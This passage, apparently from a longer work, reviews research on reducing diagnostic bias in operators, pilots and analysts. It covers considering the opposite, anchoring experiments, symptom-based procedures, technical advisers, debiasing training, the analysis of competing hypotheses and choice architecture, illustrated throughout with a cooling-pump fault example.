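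If the arguments themselves made the difference, experts who gave more of them should have moved further from the anchor. With the 5,000-mark anchor, experts who gave more arguments did tend to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.39). With the 2,800-mark anchor, the correlation should have been positive, but it was −0.23. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the usual level in a two-sided test. The experts also found it harder to argue against the low price, giving an average of 1.3 arguments against it and 2.7 against the high one.

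A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee better estimates. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. After the 5,000-mark anchor, counterarguments lowered the average estimate from 3,563 to 3,130, which is slightly closer to the first value but much further from the second.

### Which way the arguments point

In the car study, the arguments always opposed the anchor. Mussweiler and colleagues therefore ran a second study, with 31 students, that varied the anchors and the arguments separately. Each student said whether Chancellor Helmut Kohl's chance of winning the next German election was above or below a given number, either 20% or 80%. The experimenters told the students that a device like a wheel of fortune had chosen the number, so they had no customer to offend and no reason to take the number as a hint. Some students then listed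 three arguments that Kohl would win, some listed three that he would lose, and some listed none. They all then estimated his chance of winning. They also answered a similar question about whether the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine would become a candidate.

The table combines both questions. It shows how far the average estimate was from the overall average for that question, in standard deviations.

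| Arguments listed | After 20% | After 80% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.39 | +0.37 | 0.76 |
| For the outcome | +0.12 | +0.89 | 0.77 |
| Against the outcome | −0.67 | −0.26 | 0.41 |

Arguments for the outcome raised the estimates after both anchors, and arguments against it lowered them. Within each row, the 80% anchor still produced higher estimates than the 20% anchor. The differences between the three gaps were not statistically significant, although the gap looks smaller in the last row. The effect of listing arguments was therefore added to the effect of the anchor, and listing them did not make people generally resistant to anchors.

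This explains why the method worked on the car experts, whose arguments pushed against each anchor. Combining different rows gives the same comparison here. Students who argued against the outcome after the 80% anchor averaged −0.26, and those who argued for it after the 20% anchor averaged +0.12. The high-anchor group averaged lower, so the arguments had more than cancelled the anchors. Among students whose arguments agreed with the anchor, the gap was 1.56, twice as large as with no arguments. Each group had only about ten students, so these figures are rough, but they show that this kind of correction can be too large as well as too small.

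An earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson gave a partly different result. People compared the chance that a Republican would win the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. The anchoring effect disappeared when they gave one reason against the number, as Mussweiler and colleagues would expect. It remained when they gave a reason that agreed with the number or gave no reason. Chapman and Johnson concluded that agreeing reasons add nothing, whereas in the German study they seemed to push estimates further. People may run out of new supporting arguments more slowly when they have to list three instead of one.

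Mussweiler and colleagues write that people who consider the opposite don't need to know the direction of the distortion. Their car study did not test this, because the experimenter told the experts which way to argue. The experts who heard 2,800 marks and gave no counterarguments valued the car at 2,520, so on average they thought 2,800 was too high. If the experimenter had asked only why 2,800 might be wrong, many of them would probably have given reasons for a still lower price, which would have increased the gap. It is therefore safer to ask specifically why a low anchor might be too low or a high anchor too high.

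Larger studies support the general finding that the method can reduce anchoring. In a survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the UK, a brief exercise in considering the opposite reduced anchoring. The preregistered *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also found smaller anchoring effects with debiasing.

The benefit is sometimes smaller than it was with the car experts. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* describes an experiment in which people rated a supplier. Among those who had seen a high anchor, considering the opposite lowered the average cost rating from 6.21 to 5.75 and the stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. These effects are about a third of a standard deviation and are statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The service rating did not change detectably.

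### Any plausible alternative

An operator who suspects the pump has failed may not know which opposite to consider, since the cause could instead be a faulty sensor, a closed valve or a clogged filter. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked whether people have to consider the exact opposite or whether considering another possibility is enough.

Their experiments used the finding that people think something is more likely after explaining why it might happen. In one, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, using materials from the research on belief perseverance. This time the information showed no relationship between taking risks and success. Students who explained why risk-takers might do better rated the relationship at 10.1 on a 13-point scale, where 7 meant no relationship. Those who explained why risk-takers might do worse rated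 it at 5.9, and a control group that explained nothing rated it at 8.2.

Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their average ratings were between 8.2 and 8.9 whichever two they had explained, and no average differed significantly from the control group's. Explaining why risk-taking might make no difference worked as well as explaining the opposite relationship.

Hirt and Markman think the method works because a second explanation makes people realise that the answer is less obvious than it seemed, so they go on to consider other possibilities. When students gave reasons for their ratings, those who had written two explanations mentioned more possible relationships, including ones they had not had to explain. Students do not seem to have simply split the difference between their two explanations, because those who explained a positive relationship and no relationship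 did not give higher ratings than those who explained a negative relationship and no relationship. Nor does the second explanation seem to have just confused them, because they were no less sure of their answers and no closer to the middle of the scale.

In the next experiment, 548 students predicted the winner of a football match between two invented high schools, Norwood and Medway. Explaining a convincing win for one team made students favour that team. Explaining both a convincing win and a close win for the same team removed most of this effect, even though these students never explained a win for the other team.

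Students who explained two Medway wins still remembered the evidence one-sidedly. Of the facts they recalled that favoured either team, 69% favoured Medway, compared with 62% in the control group. Yet their predictions did not differ significantly from the control group's. A less biased judgment therefore did not require a balanced memory, which is hard to reconcile with Mussweiler and colleagues' explanation of anchoring. But estimating a quantity and predicting a winner are different tasks, so both explanations could be right.

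A third experiment found that the alternative has to be plausible. In 1993, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in one division of the US National League and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Most of them first had to explain why the Expos might win, and some also explained why another team might.

| Teams whose win people explained | Estimated chance that the Expos would finish first |
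|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were in their first season, and almost nobody expected them to win. Trying to explain how they might win hardly reduced the fans' confidence in the Expos. The other alternatives did reduce it, including the one fans chose themselves, so people don't need an expert to supply the alternative.

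The method removed only the bias that the experimenters had created. Fans who explained nothing still gave the Expos a 46% chance in a division of seven teams, although on average they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly higher. These fans may have been overconfident to begin with, and a second explanation brought the other fans back to about the same level.

### When the method backfires

Thinking of too many alternatives might strengthen a belief. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but those who had to list ten found it difficult, and their hindsight bias increased. Sanna and colleagues proposed that people took the difficulty as a sign that the event could have gone few other ways. Two experiments on belief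 perseverance showed a similar pattern.

This result depends on the ease-of-retrieval effect, the idea that people judge by how easily examples come to mind as well as by what the examples are. The evidence for that effect is now in serious doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias alone can explain 200 significant results for the effect, and that the only registered replication did not support it. A companion article, *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), examines whether Sanna's studies, including this one, inflated the average in a meta-analysis of the effect.

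People can avoid the risk, whether or not it is real, by asking for two or three good objections and not treating a struggle to find more as evidence for the belief. Nobody in the experiments on overconfidence and car prices had to reach a target of ten reasons. The volunteers who listed everything they could think of wrote about three per question, counting both sides.

Someone else can also provide the arguments, which avoids the difficulty. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, told participants that a study they had read was invented. Some then had to write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion, while others received three and spent time considering them. According to a follow-up article, *Enhancing misinformation correction*, providing the arguments works better than older techniques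 in which people write explanations themselves. A colleague who can say why the sensor might be faulty may therefore help more than an instruction to think of reasons. But the crew also has to listen to the colleague, which did not happen at Halden when two crew members kept suggesting a test of generator 2.

A more basic limitation is that the method can create bias. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that people who wrongly think something has influenced them may distort an accurate judgment. Even when the influence is real, people can overcorrect. In an experiment by Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), participants did a task that brought a personality trait to mind, then judged someone in what seemed to be an unrelated study. Their judgments normally moved towards the trait. When the experimenters reminded them of the earlier task, their judgments moved away from it, apparently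 because they tried to correct for the task's influence.

### Applying the method to the pump and the sensor

When the low-flow alarm sounds on the cooling line, the operator is right to be 75% sure that the pump has failed. Thinking of reasons why it might not be the pump doesn't justify changing that figure. If the operator lowers it to 60% to seem open-minded, and then correctly adjusts for a normal motor current, they will end up at 25% instead of the correct 40%. The operator should use the method to decide what to check and how to interpret it, and change the probability only when there is new evidence.

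The first step is to name a plausible rival explanation, such as a faulty sensor. Considering an unlikely coincidence, such as three separate valves failing at once, could leave the operator as confident about the pump as before, just as considering the Marlins left people as confident in the Expos. It may help if operators think of the possible causes themselves. Hirt and Markman cite a 1994 study by Koehler in which people who came up with their own hypotheses considered more alternatives, and were less overconfident, than people who evaluated a hypothesis they were given.

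The operator then asks what they would see with a faulty sensor but not with a failed pump. The answer is probably a normal motor current, so they should check the current. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) call this approach strong inference, in which people start with plausible alternatives and then collect the data that distinguish between them.

Suppose the current is normal, and the operator is tempted to decide that failed pumps often leave it normal. They can ask the question from the capital punishment experiment about how they would have treated the opposite result. An abnormal current has a probability of 0.8 with a failed pump and 0.1 with a faulty sensor, so the operator would have counted it as 8 to 1 evidence for a failed pump. A normal current with a failed pump must then have a probability of only 0.2. The operator can't now raise this to 0.6, because an abnormal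 current would then have been only 4 to 1 evidence.

This check works best if the operator answers the question before looking at the current, because afterwards they can easily believe they would have been sceptical of either result.

The method needs more care with numbers. Suppose a colleague says the equipment can probably run for 30 minutes without cooling, and the operator had thought it was closer to 15. Asking "why might 30 be wrong?" could produce reasons for 40 as easily as reasons for 20. Since the colleague's figure is likely to pull the operator's estimate upwards, the operator should ask why the equipment might overheat sooner. For example, it may already have been hot when the alarm sounded, or the flow may have been falling for some time. But if the colleague has just read 30 minutes in the equipment manual, the operator should usually accept that figure.

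## Reducing diagnostic error at work

An operator who knows how to consider the opposite still has to remember to do it while alarms are sounding. Most trials of training against bias have tested people who had time to think. Control rooms also rely on written procedures and independent advisers, but the evidence on how these affect diagnosis comes mainly from small simulator studies.

### Acting safely without a diagnosis

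Making the response depend less on the diagnosis can limit the harm when the diagnosis is wrong. Older emergency procedures at nuclear plants typically dealt with one event each, such as a broken pipe, so the crew had to identify the event before choosing a procedure. After Three Mile Island, the industry moved towards symptom-based procedures, in which crews respond to what they observe, whatever the cause.

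Andersen and colleagues describe how such procedures work. Operators learn the conditions for starting each one, such as an emergency shutdown of the reactor. The procedure then takes them through a series of checks and actions that bring the symptoms under control, without requiring them to know what caused the problem.

A symptom-based procedure for the cooling line might have three steps:

1. If the flow reads low, start the spare pump.
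2. If the flow still reads low after two minutes, check the temperature of the equipment downstream every minute.
3. If the temperature passes 80°C, shut the process down.

These steps protect the equipment from a failed pump, a closed valve or a clogged filter, without shutting down a working plant because of a faulty flow sensor. They also work for causes that nobody has thought of. Engineers can choose the 80°C limit in advance, when they have time to calculate it and no diagnosis to defend.

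At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency water because the level in the pressurizer was high. If a rule had made them keep the pumps running until the pressure was high enough to stop the reactor's water from boiling, it would have prevented most of the damage, even if nobody had suspected the stuck valve.

A procedure can only cover symptoms that its writers expected, and the right response sometimes depends on what caused the symptoms. In the Halden simulator study, which included leaks in two steam generators, the researchers designed the emergencies so that following the procedures would not be enough.

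Once they had started the emergency procedures, all but one of the crews stopped pursuing the samples that could have revealed the second leak. In the other emergency, several crews decided not to look for the leaks because the procedures did not require it. Andersen and colleagues suggest that procedures which do not require a diagnosis may discourage crews from considering other explanations.

This is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because every crew had the procedures. The crews may instead have been too busy to pursue the samples. In the larger American study by Roth and colleagues, most crews found a leak that their procedures did not cover, so detailed procedures don't always stop people from looking for a cause.

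One remedy is to add a step that prompts the crew to reconsider its diagnosis, such as "obtain the sample result for every steam generator before continuing". Andersen and colleagues recommend designing procedures with these biases in mind, but they did not test any such change. An extra step takes time, so it is most useful where the result could change what the crew does next.

### Advisers and newcomers

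After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator also required plants to have a shift technical adviser, someone with engineering training who advises the control room crew during an emergency. The adviser doesn't operate the controls, so they should have more attention free to notice readings that don't fit the crew's explanation.

A second opinion helps most when it is independent. Suppose a supervisor and an adviser each miss the real fault in 30% of difficult emergencies. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it in only 9%. If the adviser misses it in 80% of the emergencies where the supervisor does, perhaps because both have become convinced of the same wrong explanation, both will miss it in 24%. The supervisor also has to listen. If their mistakes are unrelated but the supervisor rejects half of the adviser's correct warnings, the crew will still miss the fault in about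 20% of emergencies.

At Halden, crews with a technical adviser did no better than crews without one. This is weak evidence that advisers are useless, because there were only five crews and they also differed in other ways. A supervisor can also overrule an adviser. In the crew whose supervisor rejected testing generator 2, the technical adviser was one of the two people who kept suggesting the test.

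In another crew, the field operator's phone call succeeded where the adviser had failed, but the operator had a measurement to report and the adviser had only a suspicion. The two cases therefore suggest that an adviser who can order a test may achieve more than one who can only recommend it. They don't show that outsiders are more persuasive than colleagues.

*An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators' Perception of Groupthink* (Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen, 2024) describes a later Halden experiment on where the adviser should sit. Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to value agreement over realistically assessing the alternatives. In earlier simulator studies, supervisors and advisers who worked side by side often formed a separate unit, and operators seemed to question each other less when they were close together.

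The experimenters therefore had five crews work through six complex emergencies, with the adviser next to the supervisor, at a separate desk or in another room. The advisers could see the plant's readings and hear the crew from all three positions. Expert observers judged that the advisers gave more independent advice from the other room. Groupthink occurred in all three arrangements, but least often when the adviser was in the other room.

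The adviser's location had no detectable effect on the crews' performance. Each episode of groupthink affected only one of several events in an emergency, so the overall scores may have been too crude to reveal a benefit. The observers presumably also knew where the adviser was sitting, which could have influenced how independent they judged the advice to be.

Kaarstad and colleagues also interviewed two crews about how to avoid groupthink. One suggestion was that the leader speak last, or not at all, because a confident statement from the leader can stop others from exploring alternatives. That might have helped the Halden crew whose supervisor dismissed a second leak, but this is advice from experienced operators rather than a measured effect. One crew warned that an indecisive leader might be worse than a domineering one.

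### Training with games and videos

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports the best-known training trial. The US intelligence community's research agency funded it to find out whether a single session could reduce biases that affect intelligence analysts. In two experiments, people recruited in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour.

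The video explained three biases, acted out examples and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players investigated a mystery and faced decisions designed to bring out the same biases. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on new problems. The three biases included confirmation bias in one experiment and anchoring in the other.

Participants took tests before the training, immediately afterwards, and again online either 8 weeks later (for confirmation bias) or 12 weeks later (for anchoring). The table shows the improvement in standardised units, where about 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

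| Training and bias | Improvement immediately afterwards | Improvement after 8 or 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Game, confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Video, confirmation bias | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Game, anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Video, anchoring | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The game reduced confirmation bias more than the video did, which suggests that practice and personal feedback helped. Both reduced anchoring by about the same amount.

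These are large effects for one session, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. People may have improved partly because they had taken a similar test before or could tell what the researchers wanted. The researchers varied which version of the test came first, so an easier final test can't explain the improvement, but practice still could.

The confirmation bias tests also drew on Wason's puzzles and the task of choosing questions to ask a stranger. Klayman and Ha showed that answers counted as biased in such tasks can be sensible elsewhere, so a better score may mean that people have learned the expected answers. But players of the game also improved on three kinds of problem it had not taught, and that improvement was still 0.65 after eight weeks.

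### A test outside the laboratory

A more demanding test is whether trained people make better decisions when nothing reminds them of the training. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) offered the confirmation bias game to graduate business students at HEC Paris. The students also had to solve a case about a motor racing team in one of their ordinary courses. Some played the game before solving the case, and others were due to play it afterwards. Nobody told them the game and the case were connected.

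In the case, the team must decide whether to race on a cold day despite a risk of engine failure. The story and the potential winnings favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed in past races, but the failures alone show no clear pattern. Another graph, on a different scale, shows the races without failures. Comparing the two shows that failure is almost certain in the cold, so the team should withdraw. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

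Most students in both groups wrongly chose to race, but the share was lower among the 182 trained students (58.8%) than among the 108 untrained ones (72.2%). The difference is 13.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 25). The published abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports this as a 19% relative reduction. The accepted manuscript reports 29%, which doesn't match the percentages.

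The students picked their own training sessions, so better decision-makers may have signed up for the earlier ones. The trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the training itself might have caused that. The effect remained after adjusting for these scores and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students whose session was within a day of the case. In that group, 50% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 86% of the untrained students. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

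In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. This suggests that the training led them to build a weaker case for the tempting choice rather than search harder for objections. However, they may have thought of these reasons after deciding, to justify their choice.

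The case can't show whether the training would help when the tempting choice is right. Students who had only become more cautious would also have withdrawn more often. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not explain the effect, but people can become more cautious without becoming less confident. A fuller test would include a case where the team should race. Operators also need to recognize when a diagnosis is correct, because doubting it can delay an urgent repair.

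### Pilots and the weather

Pilots who are qualified to fly only when they can see where they are going sometimes continue into cloud, often with fatal results. In his doctoral thesis, *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions*, Walmsley (2016) found that a shorter form of training, a lecture on considering the alternative, did not improve weather judgments in a study of 101 trainee pilots.

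About half of the trainees heard a lecture that explained the biases, why they were dangerous and how to counter them. All the trainees then read weather forecasts and looked at simulated views from a cockpit. Every view showed a cloud base at 2,500 feet and visibility of 16 kilometres. The forecasts, which served as anchors, predicted either much better or much worse conditions.

| Average estimate | After poor forecast | After good forecast | Gap |
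|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud height, no lecture | 1,604 feet | 2,417 feet | 813 feet |
| Cloud height, lecture | 1,600 feet | 2,326 feet | 726 feet |
| Visibility, no lecture | 9.8 km | 13.9 km | 4.1 km |
| Visibility, lecture | 11.3 km | 14.9 km | 3.6 km |

The lecture was meant to make trainees rely less on the forecast. The gaps were slightly smaller afterward, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. The gaps are not entirely errors, because trainees could reasonably give a forecast some weight.

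Walmsley also showed the trainees pictures of worsening weather and asked which of three statements would be most useful for deciding whether to continue. Two gave reasons to continue, such as that another aircraft had recently got through, and one gave a reason to stop, such as that the cloud was too low. *Debiasing visual pilots' weather-related decision making* (2017), by Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey, reports that the attempts to reduce anchoring and confirmation bias both failed. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

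Walmsley attributes the failure on anchoring to the trainees not knowing which way to correct. In the car experiment, the experimenter told the experts which way to argue. A pilot reading an old forecast or an operator hearing a colleague's guess doesn't know whether it is too optimistic or too pessimistic. The method may therefore work less well at work than in experiments that reveal the direction of the error.

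The lecture was also short and included no practice with personal feedback, unlike the game that helped the business students. That may be why it didn't reduce confirmation bias, but the two studies also differed in their participants, tasks and measures. Earlier, a brief presentation had failed to help trainee pilots choose better landmarks for checking their position.

Flying experience may not correct these errors either. In a separate experiment, Walmsley asked 300 pilots to judge other pilots' decisions to fly in doubtful weather. The participants thought a decision was better if the flight had ended safely, even though the information available before take-off was the same. A pilot who gets through bad weather by luck may therefore conclude that flying was a good decision and take the same risk again.

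### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Instead of training people to resist bias in general, an organisation can give them a method for comparing explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses for intelligence analysts. They draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and mark whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. For the cooling line, the table might look like this:

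| Evidence | Failed pump | Faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Low-flow alarm | Consistent | Consistent |
| Alarm repeats | Consistent | Consistent |
| Normal motor current | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The table shows that the repeated alarm doesn't distinguish between the two faults. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which here is the faulty sensor. They also check how far this conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, and list future observations that could change it.

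The scoring rule has a serious weakness because it ignores how common each cause is. In the original example, the method still gives the right answer. But suppose that failed pumps cause 20 alarms for every one from a faulty sensor, instead of three. After the normal current, the odds are still

20 × 0.22 = 4.4 to 1

in favour of the pump, a probability of about 82%. The table would look exactly the same and would still favour the sensor.

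Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. The researchers randomly chose half to receive the standard half-day of training and use the method, while the others worked as they wished. The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him. They knew how common each tribe was and what share of its members had each characteristic, so the researchers could calculate the right answer.

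| Result | Used the method | Worked as they wished |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Took account of how common each tribe was | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The method made analysts more thorough in some ways but hardly more likely to reach the right answer. The sample was too small to rule out a substantial benefit or harm, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points worse to 29 better. The task also exposed the method's main weakness by giving exact figures for how common each tribe was, which analysts rarely have in real work.

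Many trained analysts did not use the method as Heuer intended. Only five of the 25 relied solely on evidence against the hypotheses, while 19 combined evidence for and against. That may have been an improvement, since Bayes' rule uses both. Sixteen of the untrained analysts drew a table without being told to, so the study partly compared two ways of using a table.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the same analysts' probability estimates. Those who had used the method gave estimates that were less coherent (for example, not adding up to 100% across the four tribes) and slightly less accurate.

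Other trials give the method little more support. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, an early test on 24 people by Paul Lehner and colleagues, found that the method reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students either training in the method or general information about bias. Both groups preferred questions that could help to clear the suspect, and they did not differ in how likely they thought the suspect was to be guilty. Only about a third of the students trained in the method said they had used its table.

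A table of evidence may still help a crew see which observations don't distinguish between its hypotheses. But the trials don't support choosing a diagnosis by counting the evidence against each one. Filling in a table also takes time, so it suits a slow investigation better than the first minutes of an emergency.

### Training people or changing their surroundings

The light that misled the operators at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve, not its position. Training could have taught them to distrust the light, but a light connected to a position sensor would have helped every operator, including those who had forgotten their training.

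*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments on debiasing and choice architecture. Debiasing gives people training, warnings or feedback. Choice architecture changes how a decision or the information for it is presented, for example by making an important figure easier to see.

| | Debiasing | Choice architecture |
|---|---|---|
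| Experiments | 32 | 62 |
| Conducted in the field | 5 | 22 |
| Average number of participants | 232 | 2,254 |

The other six experiments combined the approaches. Both approaches reduced many kinds of bias, but no experiment compared them directly. The evidence for choice architecture looks stronger because it comes from larger samples and more field tests, but much of it concerns decisions such as saving for retirement or choosing a healthier drink, where the designer already knows which option to encourage. In diagnosis, the designer does not know the right answer in advance and so cannot make it the default.

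Fasolo and colleagues propose that debiasing is better for complex or unfamiliar problems and for the early stages of a decision, when people are still gathering information, and that choice architecture is better once someone has identified the best option. They offer this as a hypothesis for future research. It applies less well to displays, which can help even if their designer doesn't know the diagnosis in advance. For example, a light that shows a valve's true position is useful whether the valve is open or closed. Similarly, Walmsley suggests making it easier for pilots to get up-to-date weather information, which would reduce the harm from anchoring on an old forecast without requiring pilots to resist anchoring.

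A plant can also combine the approaches. In one experiment in the review, doctors received a checklist, warnings and changed defaults to reduce prescribing errors. On the cooling line, the display could show the motor current next to the flow, and training could teach operators why a normal current matters. Such combinations had mixed results in the review, so adding training to a better display won't necessarily reduce diagnostic errors further.

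Only two of the 100 experiments in Fasolo and colleagues' review tested group decisions, although control rooms and cockpits depend on crews. The review excluded complex computer-based decision aids, so it can't show whether a program that suggests possible faults would help. It also covered only journals with above-average influence, which may be less likely to publish studies of failed remedies.

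Testing a remedy would require far more crews than most simulator studies have had. Suppose 40% of crews misdiagnose a difficult fault, and a new display would halve that to 20%. With one emergency per crew, an experiment would need about 80 crews with the display and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Giving each crew several emergencies would reduce the number of crews needed. In some of those emergencies, the obvious diagnosis should be correct, so that researchers can check whether the remedy makes crews slower to act when they are right the first time.
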